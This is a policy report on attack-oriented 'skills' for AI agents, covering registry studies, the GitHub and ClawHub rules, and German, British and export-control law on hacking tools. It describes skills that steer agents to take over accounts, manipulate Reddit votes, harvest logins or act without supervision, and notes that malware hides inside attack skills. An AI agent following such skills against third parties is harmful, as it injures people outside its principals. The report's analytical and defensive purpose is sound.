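| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber attacks | 10.6 | 11.9 |
| Privacy violations | 23.1 | 4.8 |
| Fraud and scams | 23.2 | 4.3 |
| Platform abuse | 19.0 | 3.1 |

Relative to its size, ClawHub has about five times as many privacy and fraud skills as the other registry, and six times as many for platform abuse, a category that includes creating accounts in bulk. Cyber attack skills make up a little over 1% of each registry. An explanation based on platform design would have to account for why the design affected fraud skills but not attack skills. A simpler possibility is that developers everywhere publish security skills at a similar rate because they share tools for their own work, while ClawHub attracts more people who automate social media and scraping.

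Download counts were available only for ClawHub. Harmful skills had a slightly higher median count than harmless ones (261 against 229), and a far smaller share of them had no downloads (2.2% against 12.6%). The counts aren't adjusted for how long each skill had been listed, which could explain some of the gap. They also don't show whether the people downloading attack skills were testers or criminals.

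Star counts, the registry's public endorsements, did not differ significantly between the two groups. Jiang and colleagues read this as a sign that users value harmful skills but avoid being publicly associated with them. That interpretation seems weakly supported, because the median was zero stars in both groups, and Xiong and Zhang found that 78% of ClawHub listings in June had neither a star nor a comment.

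### Other counts of what skills are for

Other studies of the same registries report very different percentages, mostly because they count different things. In *Red Skills or Blue Skills?*, Hu, Shang and Zhang (2026) examined 26,502 ClawHub skills collected up to 18 March 2026, the same cutoff date as the CISPA study. ClawHub's own signals marked more than 30% of them as suspicious or malicious, over three times the share that Jiang and colleagues called harmful.

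By the end of May, ClawHub's automated review had rated 38% of the skills in Koc and colleagues' dataset suspicious and 0.3% malicious. Neither figure measures how many skills were meant for use against third parties.

Hu and colleagues also looked at who publishes the risky skills. Publishers with many skills tended to have many risky ones, and many of the top contributors were companies or organisations with no malicious aim. The risk came from what their skills did, such as running code or calling outside services. A measurement without publishers' names leaves out this kind of context.

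Some studies mix the two kinds of harm. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, found 49 that were likely malicious. Most of its named examples, such as a job-application skill that collects the user's LinkedIn login, would harm the installer. Another secretly runs several accounts to manipulate votes on Reddit, which would harm other people on the site.

*OpenSkillRisk* (2026), a benchmark for testing agents against risky third-party skills, excludes any skill whose stated task is already "overtly offensive, abusive, exploitative, or attack-oriented", as well as skills whose behaviour is merely dual-use. This makes sense for a test of hidden dangers, but the excluded skills are the ones that Jiang and colleagues set out to count, so a model could do well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

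General surveys of what skills do are not much help with attack skills either. In *Agent Skills*, Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026) sorted 40,285 listings from skills.sh by purpose and put 54.7% under software engineering. They had no category for offensive security and placed security auditing under debugging and analysis.

Ling and colleagues then had a model read each full SKILL.md and assign one of four risk levels based on the worst that could happen. It rated 9% as critical, a level that includes running arbitrary commands and handling passwords. This effects test is broad, since a server administrator's skill can be rated critical as easily as an attacker's. They also found that 46% of listings shared a name with at least one other, so a count of listings may include some skills several times.

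*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) has a category for security and red-team skills (a red team plays the attacker in an exercise). Of 1,218 skills sampled from Skills.Rest and another marketplace, 89 belonged to it. The sample deliberately included extra skills with rare vulnerabilities, so these figures don't give the category's true share.

An automated detector flagged 60 of those 89 skills. The researchers reviewed the 60 by hand and judged that 41 behaved like legitimate security tools, while 19 showed warning signs such as hidden data theft or deceptive descriptions. They concluded that their detection "cannot determine intent" for this category.

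Those 19 show that attack skills are also a good place to hide malware, because a reader expects alarming code in them. The other 41 passed, but that means only that they didn't seem to act against the person who installed them. Jiang and colleagues could have classed many of the same tools as harmful without contradicting that verdict.

A skill can also pass a scan and still break an operator's rules. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) looked at 29,257 ClawHub skills that three scanners and ClawHub's own review all rated clean, and found 705 that tell the agent to take actions many operators forbid without supervision. Of these, 506 came from one company's catalogue, which repeated the same installation line throughout. The paper calls such findings evidence "of policy-relevant capability, not of malice".

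None of these studies reliably measures what share of all skills are offensive-security skills. The 1,134 skills flagged in the CISPA study are about 1.2% of its total, but they include false positives and leave out any testing skill that the judging model considered acceptable. The ClawHub registry has also changed. Xiong and Zhang counted 65,175 listings in June, more than twice as many as Jiang and colleagues had collected in March.

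### What happened after the disclosure

Jiang and colleagues reported their findings to both registries and say that some harmful skills then disappeared. They don't say how many, from which registry or in which categories, so it's unclear whether the removals included security skills or only other kinds, such as fraud tools.

The removals also don't show that either registry adopted the study's standard. OpenClaw's own rules for ClawHub exclude skills built to scam people or invade privacy, and many of the reported skills would have broken those rules.

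Jiang and colleagues recommend that registries check what a skill is for as well as scanning it for malware. For the most sensitive categories, such as weapons, election interference and the high-risk professions, they suggest verifying publishers' identities and having experts review skills before they are listed. Their examples don't include cyber attacks, although that was their largest category and the one where knowing the publisher might help most.

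## What GitHub and ClawHub allow in their written rules

GitHub, where many skill authors keep their files, wrote most of its current policy on attack code in 2021, after a dispute over an exploit for a product made by its owner, Microsoft. ClawHub's rules are newer and look stricter, but a publisher can satisfy an important part of them by describing a skill in the right way.

### The Exchange exploit of March 2021

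On 2 March 2021, Microsoft released patches for four flaws in its email software, Exchange Server, that became known as ProxyLogon. Hackers linked to the Chinese state were already exploiting them to break into servers. A week later, the researcher Nguyen Jang posted a proof of concept for two of the flaws on GitHub. Experts said an attacker could adapt it with little effort to take control of an unpatched server, according to The Cyber Post.

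The exploit code stayed on GitHub for about six hours. GitHub said it removed the code after reports that the flaw was "being actively exploited" and cited a rule against "active" exploits, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) attributes the removal to Microsoft's security team.

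The case for removal was that a patch protects only the servers it is installed on. Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021) reported that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched and expressed some sympathy for Microsoft. Other analysts noted that small organisations often can't patch quickly. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary urged researchers to publish defensive advice instead of exploit code.

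Critics, including Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, replied at the time that working exploits get many organisations to patch. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* adds that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers shared it on underground forums. Some researchers suspected a double standard because GitHub hosted exploits for other companies' products, though SecurityWeek notes that GitHub had removed some of those too.

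GitHub later let Jang and others upload the code again, and copies had reached other sites in the meantime. It is unknown whether the removal prevented any break-ins.

### From the April draft to the June rule

On 29 April, GitHub published draft rules and invited comments for 30 days. Its chief security officer, Hanley, explained in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021) that GitHub wanted to separate "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research.

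GitHub's existing rule prohibited content containing "any active malware or exploits". Read literally, that covered Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits that professional security testers use every day, although GitHub had never enforced the rule that way. The draft rule prohibited malware and exploits only "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". GitHub considered the draft narrower than the existing rule, but most commenters thought it was broader.

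Their main objection was that authors can't control who uses their code. Robert Graham of Errata Security pointed out that criminals' programs already downloaded his code automatically, which technically put him in breach of the draft. Commenters raised the same problem with Mimikatz, a password-extraction tool that helped expose weaknesses in Windows and that nearly every serious attacker also uses. One participant in the public discussion that vollmera (2021) opened for GitHub warned that attackers could get a defender's tool taken down by using it in an attack.

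Others asked who would decide what counted as harm. Jason Lang of TrustedSec said one person might apply the word to a single proof of concept and another to all of Metasploit. The draft also asked authors for a security contact, which worried people who publish anonymously to avoid legal threats.

A commenter proposed a different kind of rule. For 30 days after a patch, GitHub would host only basic proofs of concept, with no ready-to-run or weaponised versions, and after that it would host anything. Defenders would have something to study while they patched, and a moderator could apply the rule by looking at the file, since it tests the exploit's design. GitHub didn't adopt it, perhaps because the difference between a basic exploit and a weaponised one is a matter of degree.

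Several participants argued that takedowns just move exploits to places where defenders are less likely to see them. One asked GitHub for statistics showing otherwise, but GitHub gave none in its closing comments. Both sides therefore argued mostly from professional experience.

Hanley conceded within days that the draft had failed to make things clearer. He wrote of dual-use projects that "we do not intend or want to adjudicate intent". His example of a real violation was a repository created to deliver malware to a specific victim. GitHub revised the text twice in May and adopted it on 4 June. The main changes in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) were explicit permission for dual-use research, a definition of "technical harm", an appeals process, and an optional security contact for authors to list.

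| Version | What GitHub barred | How it would apply to Jang's code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before June 2021 | Any "active" malware or exploits | GitHub could remove it, and could also have removed standard testing tools. |
| April 2021 draft | Malware or exploits that support ongoing, harmful attacks | GitHub could remove it once attackers used it, whatever Jang had intended. |
| Final rule, as it reads in 2026 | Content that directly supports unlawful attacks and had no dual-use purpose before the abuse | The ban wouldn't apply to research code. GitHub could still restrict it temporarily during very widespread abuse. |

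GitHub prefers to restrict a file by putting it behind a login, which makes it harder for malware to fetch the file automatically but still lets researchers read it. That doesn't work for a *gist*, the simple format for sharing snippets that Jang had used, so GitHub may remove a gist as a last resort. Under the final rule, it could still remove code like Jang's, but the reason it gave in March 2021, that attackers were exploiting the flaw, would no longer be enough. The code itself must be widely abused in an attack that uses GitHub to distribute it.

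### Applying GitHub's rule

GitHub mostly uses an end-use test, applied after the event. It first assumes that the author means well, then acts if someone uses the content in an attack. To establish this, a moderator would need abuse reports, a malware sample that fetches the file from GitHub, or download records that fit an attack. This is better evidence than most registries will ever have, because it concerns something that has happened.

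The rule still contains an intent test, despite Hanley's assurance. The binding clause in GitHub's acceptable use policies requires a moderator to decide whether, before the abuse, the content had any "implicit or explicit dual-use purpose". That may be easy for a repository containing one company's internal addresses and a program to attack them. A general attack tool will nearly always have had such a purpose, so in practice GitHub leaves general tools alone.

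Most attack skills would pass for the same reason. Evidence of abuse would also be hard to get, because GitHub would see only one ordinary download if a criminal copied the folder and had an agent read the local copy from then on. An exception would be a skill whose script fetches attack code from GitHub each time it runs.

GitHub also defines technical harm narrowly, as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service and data loss. Guessing a password and secretly reading another person's email causes none of these, unless "data loss" includes copying, as it sometimes does in the security industry.

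Two later cases suggest that the policy on dual-use content doesn't explain everything GitHub removes. In May 2026, GitHub banned a researcher known as Nightmare-Eclipse, who had published exploits for Windows flaws before Microsoft fixed them. *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits*, from Tom's Hardware, found it hard to tell whether the researcher had been uncooperative or Microsoft had handled the reports badly. In the 2021 discussion, one participant, who was not speaking for GitHub, read the new rule as treating patched and unpatched flaws alike. On that reading, publishing exploits for unpatched flaws wouldn't by itself justify a ban.

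The bans did little to deter this researcher. According to Notebookcheck (2026), the rival site GitLab suspended the researcher's account within days for hosting weaponised exploits, and the researcher then carried on from a personal blog.

In the other case, described in Indicator's *GitHub restricting accounts with OSINT and dark web resources*, Roelof Temmingh, who created the investigation platform Maltego, was adding links to tools for researching names, email addresses and cryptocurrency wallets when his page and account disappeared from public view. He wasn't publishing exploits, and a list of links is far from direct support for an attack. If the restriction was a mistake, GitHub's generous written rule didn't prevent it, and only an appeal could correct it.

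GitHub also makes an exception, relevant to skills, for npm, its registry of JavaScript packages. It treats npm as a place for installing and running code, "and not for research". A participant in the 2021 discussion asked whether researchers could use npm to demonstrate tricks that get developers to install an impostor package, and was told that GitHub would remove such demonstrations to protect users. So a researcher may publish an attack on GitHub for others to study but shouldn't expect to keep it on npm, where someone might install it by accident.

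A skill registry is like npm in this respect, since one command installs a skill and an agent may then act on it. But the npm exception is meant to protect whoever installs the package. It doesn't address packages that do what the installer wants but harm someone else.

### ClawHub's content rules

ClawHub's *Acceptable Usage* page lists allowed and disallowed content in separate tables. The closest allowed category for a penetration tester is "Defensive security, moderation, and abuse review". OpenClaw requires tools in this category to be "framed for authorized review", to preserve evidence, and to keep human approval boundaries clear.

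A moderator can check whether a skill's description mentions authorised work, but anyone can add that line. The condition therefore tests the publisher's intent with only the publisher's own description as evidence. It will catch people who advertise a skill for breaking into strangers' accounts. It may also catch a careless tester who lists what the skill can attack but leaves out permission because other testers would assume it.

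The other two conditions are more useful because they concern what the skill does. A moderator can read the instructions and check whether they tell the agent to keep a log and stop for approval before a risky step. Both conditions favour the way professionals work, since a tester has to report to a client. But whoever installs the skill can delete the approval step from the text file in a few seconds.

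The table of disallowed content has an entry for "Unauthorized access or security bypass". It lists several techniques, including authentication bypass (getting past a login), account takeover and reusable session theft. Penetration testers do all three with permission. The entry's title suggests that permission matters, but the list has no exception for authorised work, and "unauthorized" may apply only to "access" and not to "security bypass".

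Authorised offensive testing therefore has no category of its own. Suppose a tester submits a skill that tries to get past the login page of a client's website. One moderator could allow it as defensive security, because the client wants to fix the weakness, while another could reject it as authentication bypass. The written rules would support either decision. Under a strict design test, a moderator would reject the skill after reading only the file. If the decision depends on permission, the rule becomes an end-use test, and the moderator would need to know whose website each future user will attack.

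Other entries cause similar problems. ClawHub bars the use of leaked data, but testers often check whether a client's passwords have appeared in a leak. Under a heading about platform abuse, it also bars automation built to avoid detection, but some red-team exercises are meant to test whether the client's defenders notice them.

OpenClaw deals with such cases in a short passage that begins "Context matters". ClawHub may accept a skill on a sensitive topic if its use is defensive or the people affected have consented, and reject another on the same topic if someone has "packaged" it for abuse. Moderators can see the packaging in the listing, but they never see where a skill is used or with whose consent. They usually have to infer this from the packaging, so they end up relying on the publisher's own description.

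Flexible wording lets moderators reject an obvious criminal kit even if it carries a disclaimer, and a precise list of banned techniques would soon be out of date. But publishers can't tell from the policy page whether a skill will be accepted, and those who fear losing their accounts may not submit it. A line stating whether ClawHub accepts attack skills for authorised testing would remove much of that uncertainty.

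### Audit labels and "purpose-aligned" findings

The content rules determine what may be listed, while the audit labels are advice on what to install. *Pass* means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. *Review* means the user should read the findings before installing, *Warn* means there is a high-impact concern, and *Malicious* means "Do not install." A separate risk level of low, medium or high describes how much power the skill has when used as intended. In OpenClaw's example, a publishing skill marked *Review* with medium risk may be legitimate but can act through the user's account.

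The skill in that example is "purpose-aligned", meaning that its capabilities fit its stated purpose. ClawHub's reviewing system, ClawScan, checks whether a capability is disclosed, whether it fits the purpose and whether the skill's stated use supports it. Users expect a security tester to send hostile traffic to a server, but the same behavior would be alarming in a recipe planner.

ClawHub's published audit *Agent Security Harness* covers a security-testing skill that sends active attack probes to other systems. ClawScan described the skill as a coherent defensive tool and reported three medium findings and two low ones. In one finding, it called the probes "purpose-aligned" but noted that they could disrupt a service if the user chose the wrong target. The skill's text tells users not to test live systems without explicit written authorisation, and the audit repeats that advice.

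This is some evidence that the defensive category can include active testing, at least when the skill has a clear warning. But ClawScan reads the skill's files without running it, so it couldn't tell whether users would obey the warning. The audit also describes the danger of unauthorised use as "operational noise or policy violations", which is a mild description of what the owner of the targeted system might suffer and makes sense mainly as a warning to the installer. The other findings concern the installer too: trust in an outside software package, exposure of the installer's credentials, an unprotected server, and sensitive material in saved reports.

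The purpose alignment test is therefore a form of design test, in which a moderator compares a skill's description with its contents. Like the coherence check, it would pass a skill openly labelled as a tool for taking over strangers' accounts, so only the separate content rules could keep that skill out. The skill's risk level might not be high either, since attacking other people's accounts may require little access to the installer's own.

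Poor documentation can affect a review verdict more than the ability to attack does. ClawHub's *Security Audit Tools* (2026) records a "suspicious" verdict in March on a package that the reviewer thought was probably a genuine auditing toolkit. The reasons were undeclared software requirements, exaggerated claims, and an instruction, not mentioned in the package's metadata, to act as a compulsory check on new installations. ClawHub's *ClawShield* (2026) records a Pass in May for another security-auditing skill, although its documentation referred to missing files. ClawHub may have changed its review between the two dates, but a publisher comparing the results would struggle to tell how many documentation faults a package can have and still pass.

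### Holds, bans and appeals

Under the procedure in ClawHub's *Security + Moderation*, an earlier document from about May 2026, a "malicious" result from the static scanner automatically put the publisher under a moderation hold. The hold hid all of the publisher's skills, and new uploads started out hidden. A single mistaken match could therefore hide every skill a security company had published.

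An administrator could lift the hold and restore the skills. The document gives "False positive from security tool scanning" as an example reason, so the maintainers evidently expected some security publishers to be held by mistake. The static scanner flagged no benign skills in Yang and colleagues' test, but this is little reassurance because they left out the risky and suspicious skills where false positives are most likely.

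Publishers could also attach a note explaining behaviour that might look odd, such as network access. ClawScan's current review still considers context from the publisher. This gives an honest tester a chance to prevent a mistake, but the note is still the publisher's own framing, so a moderator would need outside evidence to verify it.

By late 2026, ClawHub had also automated some of its enforcement against accounts. OpenClaw checks publishers daily for signs of abuse and can send an automatic warning when the signs reach a threshold. If the publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible scan after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act on the account without further review. It excludes less certain signals from this process and doesn't promise a warning when abuse is obvious.

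A banned publisher can use an appeal form. If the scanner blocks a version of a skill, the publisher can download the scan results, fix the listing and upload a new version. This helps a publisher who forgot to declare a password, but it helps much less if the scanner blocked the skill because of the attack technique itself. The technique is the reason the skill exists, so the publisher can change only how the skill describes it.

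When GitHub restricts dual-use content, it contacts the owner and makes the restriction temporary where possible, and it states that it does not aim to remove the content permanently. ClawHub makes no equivalent commitment for dual-use skills, but it publishes the findings behind its audits, so an author or user can see what the reviewer objected to.

### Other registries

The most visible check on skills.sh is a set of results from outside scanners run by Gen, Socket and Snyk, as Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes. These results can mix danger to the installer with danger to others, as Gen's report on the red-team skill does, so a moderator couldn't use them directly as a rule on attack skills.

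The security firm Trail of Bits recommends that organisations avoid public registries for sensitive work and maintain their own approved collections. An organisation that does this can apply an end-user test, because it knows which employees are on its testing team. It can also apply an end-use test, because it can ask them for the client's written permission. Independent testers and students have no employer to run such a collection, so they will depend on the public sites.

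Skills.Rest mostly links to files on GitHub, so GitHub's rules determine whether those files stay online, regardless of what Skills.Rest lists. If ClawHub rejects an attack skill under its ban on authentication bypass, the author can usually publish the same folder on GitHub, whose general permission for dual-use research would cover it.

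## Intent tests in German and British laws on hacking tools

Moving a rejected skill from ClawHub to GitHub does not change the criminal law that applies to its author. Countries that join the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime agree to make it a crime to supply some hacking tools, even if nobody ever uses them. The same tool can be legal or illegal depending on what someone meant it for, so courts applying these laws have to judge intent, which GitHub told its users in 2021 it did not want to do.

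### Article 6 of the Budapest Convention

The Council of Europe opened the Convention on Cybercrime for signature in November 2001. Article 6 covers making, selling, obtaining for use, importing or distributing a device, including a computer program, that is "designed or adapted primarily" for unauthorised access, illegal interception, or interference with data or systems. The *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001) explains that criminals have a strong incentive to acquire such tools, which could create a black market, so the drafters wanted to act before any attack took place. They cited a 1929 treaty on counterfeit money as a precedent.

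The drafters considered two other rules. One would have covered only tools built exclusively or specifically for crime, but they thought prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that. The other would have covered every tool, so that guilt depended entirely on the accused person's state of mind. "Primarily" was the compromise, and they expected it to "usually exclude dual-use devices". (Export law has a comparable phrase, "specially designed".)

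Article 6 combines this design test with an intent test. The accused must have direct intent that someone use the tool for an offence, so expecting some misuse isn't enough. A separate paragraph exempts authorised testing and the protection of computer systems.

The drafters also meant "making available" to include compiling links that help people find such tools. That could include running a directory like Skills.Rest, though the direct-intent requirement should protect a directory that lists skills indiscriminately.

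All this is a minimum standard, and countries can legislate more broadly. Germany and Britain both did.

### Germany's section 202c

Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in August 2007. The Constitutional Court's decision, BVerfG (2009), reprints the original text. The section set a penalty of up to a year in prison for preparing unauthorised access or interception by making, obtaining, selling or distributing computer programs "whose purpose is the commission of such an act". Cross-references extended the section to preparing to alter data or sabotage computers.

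The German law omits the word "primarily". The omission looks deliberate, because the government said in its explanation of the bill that a program need not be meant exclusively for crime, as long as crime was one of its objective purposes. Stuckenberg had warned in a *Stellungnahme* (expert statement) to parliament that even harmless everyday programs can be used for these crimes, so mere suitability for crime must not be enough.

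The upper house asked whether the bill protected people who use hacking tools in good faith. The government replied that dual-use tools fell outside the bill. Parliament's legal committee added that courts should follow the Convention and read the section as covering only programs made primarily for crime. Parliament then passed the text unchanged. Schuster (2008) found that these materials gave contradictory indications of what "purpose" meant, and that one possible reading covered tools with both legal and illegal uses.

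Three people challenged the section in the Constitutional Court.

- **A manager at a security company** used dual-use tools for penetration tests, along with malware from anonymous hacker forums.
- **A computer science professor in Berlin** gave students security tools and posted them on his home page, where anyone could download them. He knew that a few students had used them to break into other people's computers.
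- **A Linux user** feared that installing nmap, a common network scanner, was already a crime.

The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that the section had caused great uncertainty among companies, researchers and employees. It argued that a program's purpose depends on the situation of its use. It also doubted that the law deterred criminals, who could still get their tools from the internet and foreign sources. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society, added that defenders and university teachers need malware.

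### How the court read "purpose"

The court declined to hear the complaints in May 2009. Someone who challenges a German statute directly has to show that it affects them personally, and a risk of prosecution counts if some reasonable reading of the statute covers what they do. The court found that no reasonable reading covered the work the complainants had described, so that work was legal and they did not meet this requirement.

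The decision depended on the difference between purpose and suitability. The court cited several dictionaries, including the Grimm brothers', to show that a purpose is something a person intends. It noted that other sections of the criminal code, such as the one on counterfeiting equipment, refer to what an item is suitable for, while section 202c does not. Germany's constitution also forbids courts from punishing conduct that the wording of a criminal statute doesn't cover.

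A program therefore falls under section 202c only if someone developed or modified it with the intention of using it for these crimes, and there is outward evidence of that intention. The court suggested that this evidence could be the program's form, or a sales policy or advertising clearly aimed at illegal use, but left the details to the criminal courts. Dual-use tools are outside the section, even if they are especially well suited to crime, so the professor and the Linux user did not risk prosecution under it.

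The manager's malware was a harder case because, given where it came from, the court thought its developers could well have meant it for crime. But the section also requires the accused to be preparing a crime, and a test that the system's owner has agreed to isn't a crime. Testers may therefore obtain such programs and share them within their company. The court advised them to reduce any remaining risk by documenting their procedures and the client's permission.

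This protection gets much weaker when a tester publishes the malware. Most German scholars held that the accused doesn't need to want a crime to happen, only to foresee one and accept it, which is a lower standard than the Convention's direct intent. The court agreed with the justice ministry that posting such a program freely on the internet suggests this state of mind.

On the court's reading, a penetration tester who writes a password-attack skill for colleagues can legally publish it on a public registry, even if criminals download it. If a criminal had written the same skill word for word and the tester found it on a forum, reposting it could be an offence, provided the criminal's purpose was outwardly apparent, for example from the forum advertisement. Two identical files can therefore differ in legal status, and a moderator could not detect the difference by comparing their contents.

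### Uncertainty after the decision

The decision should have reassured most researchers, but in January 2013 a draft amendment in a parliamentary inquiry commission, Bundestag (2013), referred to continuing uncertainty in security companies and universities. It recommended evaluating how the new hacking offences affected the search for security flaws, and wording them more precisely if necessary. It also cited a public proposal to delete section 202c.

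Kerner, a defence lawyer, was still explaining the section to hackers at the Chaos Computer Club's congress at the end of 2019. According to its abstract, the talk, *Hackerparagraph § 202c StGB*, was to cover the legal position and an example from practice.

The chilling effect probably outlasted the decision by several years, at least as legal doubt, but this evidence does not show how much work people gave up. The 2013 draft is a political text whose drafters wanted a review, and a conference talk shows interest in the law more than fear of it. Some of the remaining caution may also have been justified, since the court had described a risk in publishing malware.

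By 2026, British companies were citing Germany as a country with less restrictive hacking laws than Britain's. They were comparing whole legal frameworks, so the comparison is weak evidence about section 202c in particular, but it suggests that the section hasn't given Germany a bad reputation among security firms abroad.

### Britain's section 3A

Section 3A of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* came into force in Scotland in October 2007 and in the rest of the UK a year later. It covers any "article", including any program or data in electronic form, whether or not anyone designed it for crime. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

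The first limb applies to a person who makes, adapts, supplies or offers an article *intending* that someone use it to commit a computer offence or help with one. The second applies to a person who supplies or offers an article *believing* that such use is likely. Publishing a tool can therefore fall under either limb, while writing one and keeping it can fall under only the first. A third limb covers obtaining an article, either to supply it for an offence or, since 2015, to use it in one.

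| Offence | Items covered | State of mind required | How authorised testers escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Convention, Article 6 | Tools designed or adapted primarily for an offence | Direct intent that someone use the tool for an offence | An explicit exemption |
| Germany, section 202c (2009 reading) | Programs whose developer meant them for crime and showed it | Foreseeing a crime and accepting it | They aren't preparing a crime |
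| Britain, intention limb | Any article | Intending its use in an offence | A test with permission isn't an offence |
| Britain, belief limb | Any article supplied or offered | Believing its use in an offence is likely | The same, but they must also consider what other recipients will do |

The Berlin professor wanted his students to use the tools lawfully, so he wouldn't break the intention limb. It is less clear whether he would break the belief limb, because he knew that a few students would misuse the tools and the Act doesn't define "likely".

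If each of 200 students independently has a 1% chance of misusing a tool, any one copy will very probably be used lawfully, but the chance that at least one student misuses the tool is about 87%. With 1,000 downloads, that chance is over 99.99%. The professor is therefore safe if "article" means the individual copy, but if it means the tool in general, almost anyone who publishes a popular security tool has reason to worry.

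### The prosecutors' guidance

The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act* guidance reduces this worry without removing it. Suspecting that someone will misuse the article isn't enough for the belief limb. Prosecutors should look at what the article does and what thought, if any, the suspect gave to who would use it. The guidance contrasts circulation to a "closed and vetted list" of security professionals with open posting. It then gives five questions for judging whether criminal use was likely:

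- Did someone develop the article primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose of committing a computer offence?
- Is it available on a wide commercial scale and sold through legitimate channels?
- Do people use it widely for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial installation base?
- How does the context of the offence compare with the article's original intended purpose?

The first question mixes two standards, because a tool can exist *primarily* for crime without that being its *sole* purpose. The Computer Crime Research Center reported that Richard Clayton, a Cambridge computer scientist, objected to the second question when the guidance first appeared, pointing out that much security software is free. His objection also applies to skills, most of which are free.

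The third and fourth questions favour established tools. Metasploit would do well on both, but a newly published skill has no users yet. The contrast between closed lists and open posting also counts against an attack skill on a public registry, even though most security researchers share their work by posting it openly.

Prosecutors can still decide that a case isn't in the public interest. The guidance's factors for computer offences include financial gain, harm to the victim, and the suspect's age and mental health, but none refers to good-faith research. When prosecutors revised the guidance in 2020, the industry campaign CyberUp argued in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* that only a change in the law would reassure researchers.

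Lewys Martin's is the only section 3A conviction among the guidance's sentencing examples. He pleaded guilty to that offence and several others after attacks on the websites of Oxford and Cambridge universities and Kent Police, and the Court of Appeal upheld his two-year sentence in 2013. In another example, a teenager named Mudd used and sold a denial-of-service program that was used in 1.7 million attacks. The attacks were strong evidence of intent in both cases, so neither case helps much in judging the intent of a researcher who publishes a tool and attacks nobody.

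### Reform plans in Britain

In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence for researchers who meet certain safeguards. The government announced changes to the Act in the King's Speech of May 2026, as part of a National Security Bill. According to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, people briefed on the plans expected the defence to cover only researchers facing prosecution for scanning internet-facing systems, and only if they stopped as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real.

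Under the proposal, only British nationals with a particular accreditation would qualify. About 300 people hold it, or 0.4% of a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would also have to do the testing personally, and the plans didn't address whether work by an AI agent would count. The proposal thus combines an end-user test with a limited end-use test. It would not help someone accused of supplying a tool under section 3A.

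The government is reportedly cautious because a broad defence could give criminals legal cover. Industry representatives reply that countries with more permissive laws, including Germany and the United States, haven't reported trouble prosecuting hackers. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

The best evidence of a chilling effect in Britain is a statement by industry bodies, also in The Record's article, that some firms already route sensitive research through other countries. These bodies are campaigning for reform, so they have an interest in emphasising the problem. Their complaint also covers the whole Act, especially its ban on unauthorised access, and nobody has separated out the effect of section 3A. One researcher told a senior police officer that they had accessed a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors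 would consider the public interest. A company can't easily buy insurance or instruct its staff based on that kind of assurance.

The same reform package includes Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let the authorities restrict what a suspected hacker does, possibly before they have enough evidence to prosecute. Police chiefs argued for the orders in July 2026, after courts jailed two young men for hacking London's transport authority (Poireault, 2026, *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders*). One of the men had twice breached bail during the investigation. The orders would restrict a person rather than a tool, which avoids the dual-use problem but requires the police to know who the person is. Adam Pilton, a security consultant, doubted that the orders would work on people skilled enough to hide what they do online.

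### Proving the intent behind a text file

The German court's two kinds of outward evidence, form and marketing, do not always reveal a skill's purpose. A skill is mostly ordinary prose, which can reveal more about its author's purpose than program code does. An instruction to choose victims who are unlikely to call the police would be hard to explain innocently. But a careful criminal would leave it out, and the remaining description of how to attack a password could be identical to a security tester's. A registry also gives every skill the same kind of listing page, so the author's description may be the only advertising to examine.

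Prosecutors usually need evidence of intent from outside the file, such as messages to buyers, payments, or attacks the author carried out. They have to identify the author before they can get it. A registry may have only an account name, and unlike the police, it can't seize a computer or search someone's messages.

An honest author can supply some of the missing evidence by giving a real name, an employer, or records of the authorised tests the skill was written for. This resembles the documentation the German court recommended, and a registry could reasonably give it weight. But a registry that treated anonymity as a sign of criminal intent would wrongly reject researchers who withhold their names to avoid legal threats.

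The two laws may also differ in whether they cover text. The British term "article" includes any electronic data, so it clearly covers a skill. Germany's Section 202c refers to "computer programs", which includes a bundled script but may not include a page of prose. The Convention's explanatory report describes a program as a set of instructions that a computer can execute to achieve an intended result. An agent following SKILL.md does something close to that, but a German court that reads criminal statutes strictly might not accept the comparison.

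Criminal courts acquit when the evidence of intent leaves a reasonable doubt. A registry that adopted the same standard would have to keep nearly every attack skill whose author had been careful not to reveal their intent. Losing a listing is a much smaller penalty than prison, so a registry can fairly act on weaker evidence.

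## The 2013 export control on intrusion software and the 2015 US proposal

Export controls let governments regulate hacking tools without proving that anyone intends a crime. Anyone who wants to send an item on a government's control list abroad must first get a licence, which gives officials a chance to ask about the buyer. In December 2013, the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement added technology for breaking into computers to their shared list. They were aiming at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments, but their wording also covered some of the information researchers send to software companies when they report a flaw.

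### The Wassenaar Arrangement and the Arab Spring

The Wassenaar Arrangement coordinates export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agree changes to the control list by consensus. The Arrangement isn't a treaty (Just Security, *Changes to Export Control Arrangement Apply to Computer Exploits and More*), so a change has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own rules. Members can't veto one another's exports, unlike in COCOM, the Cold War body that the Arrangement replaced. Several important countries, including China and Israel, never joined (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019, *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*).

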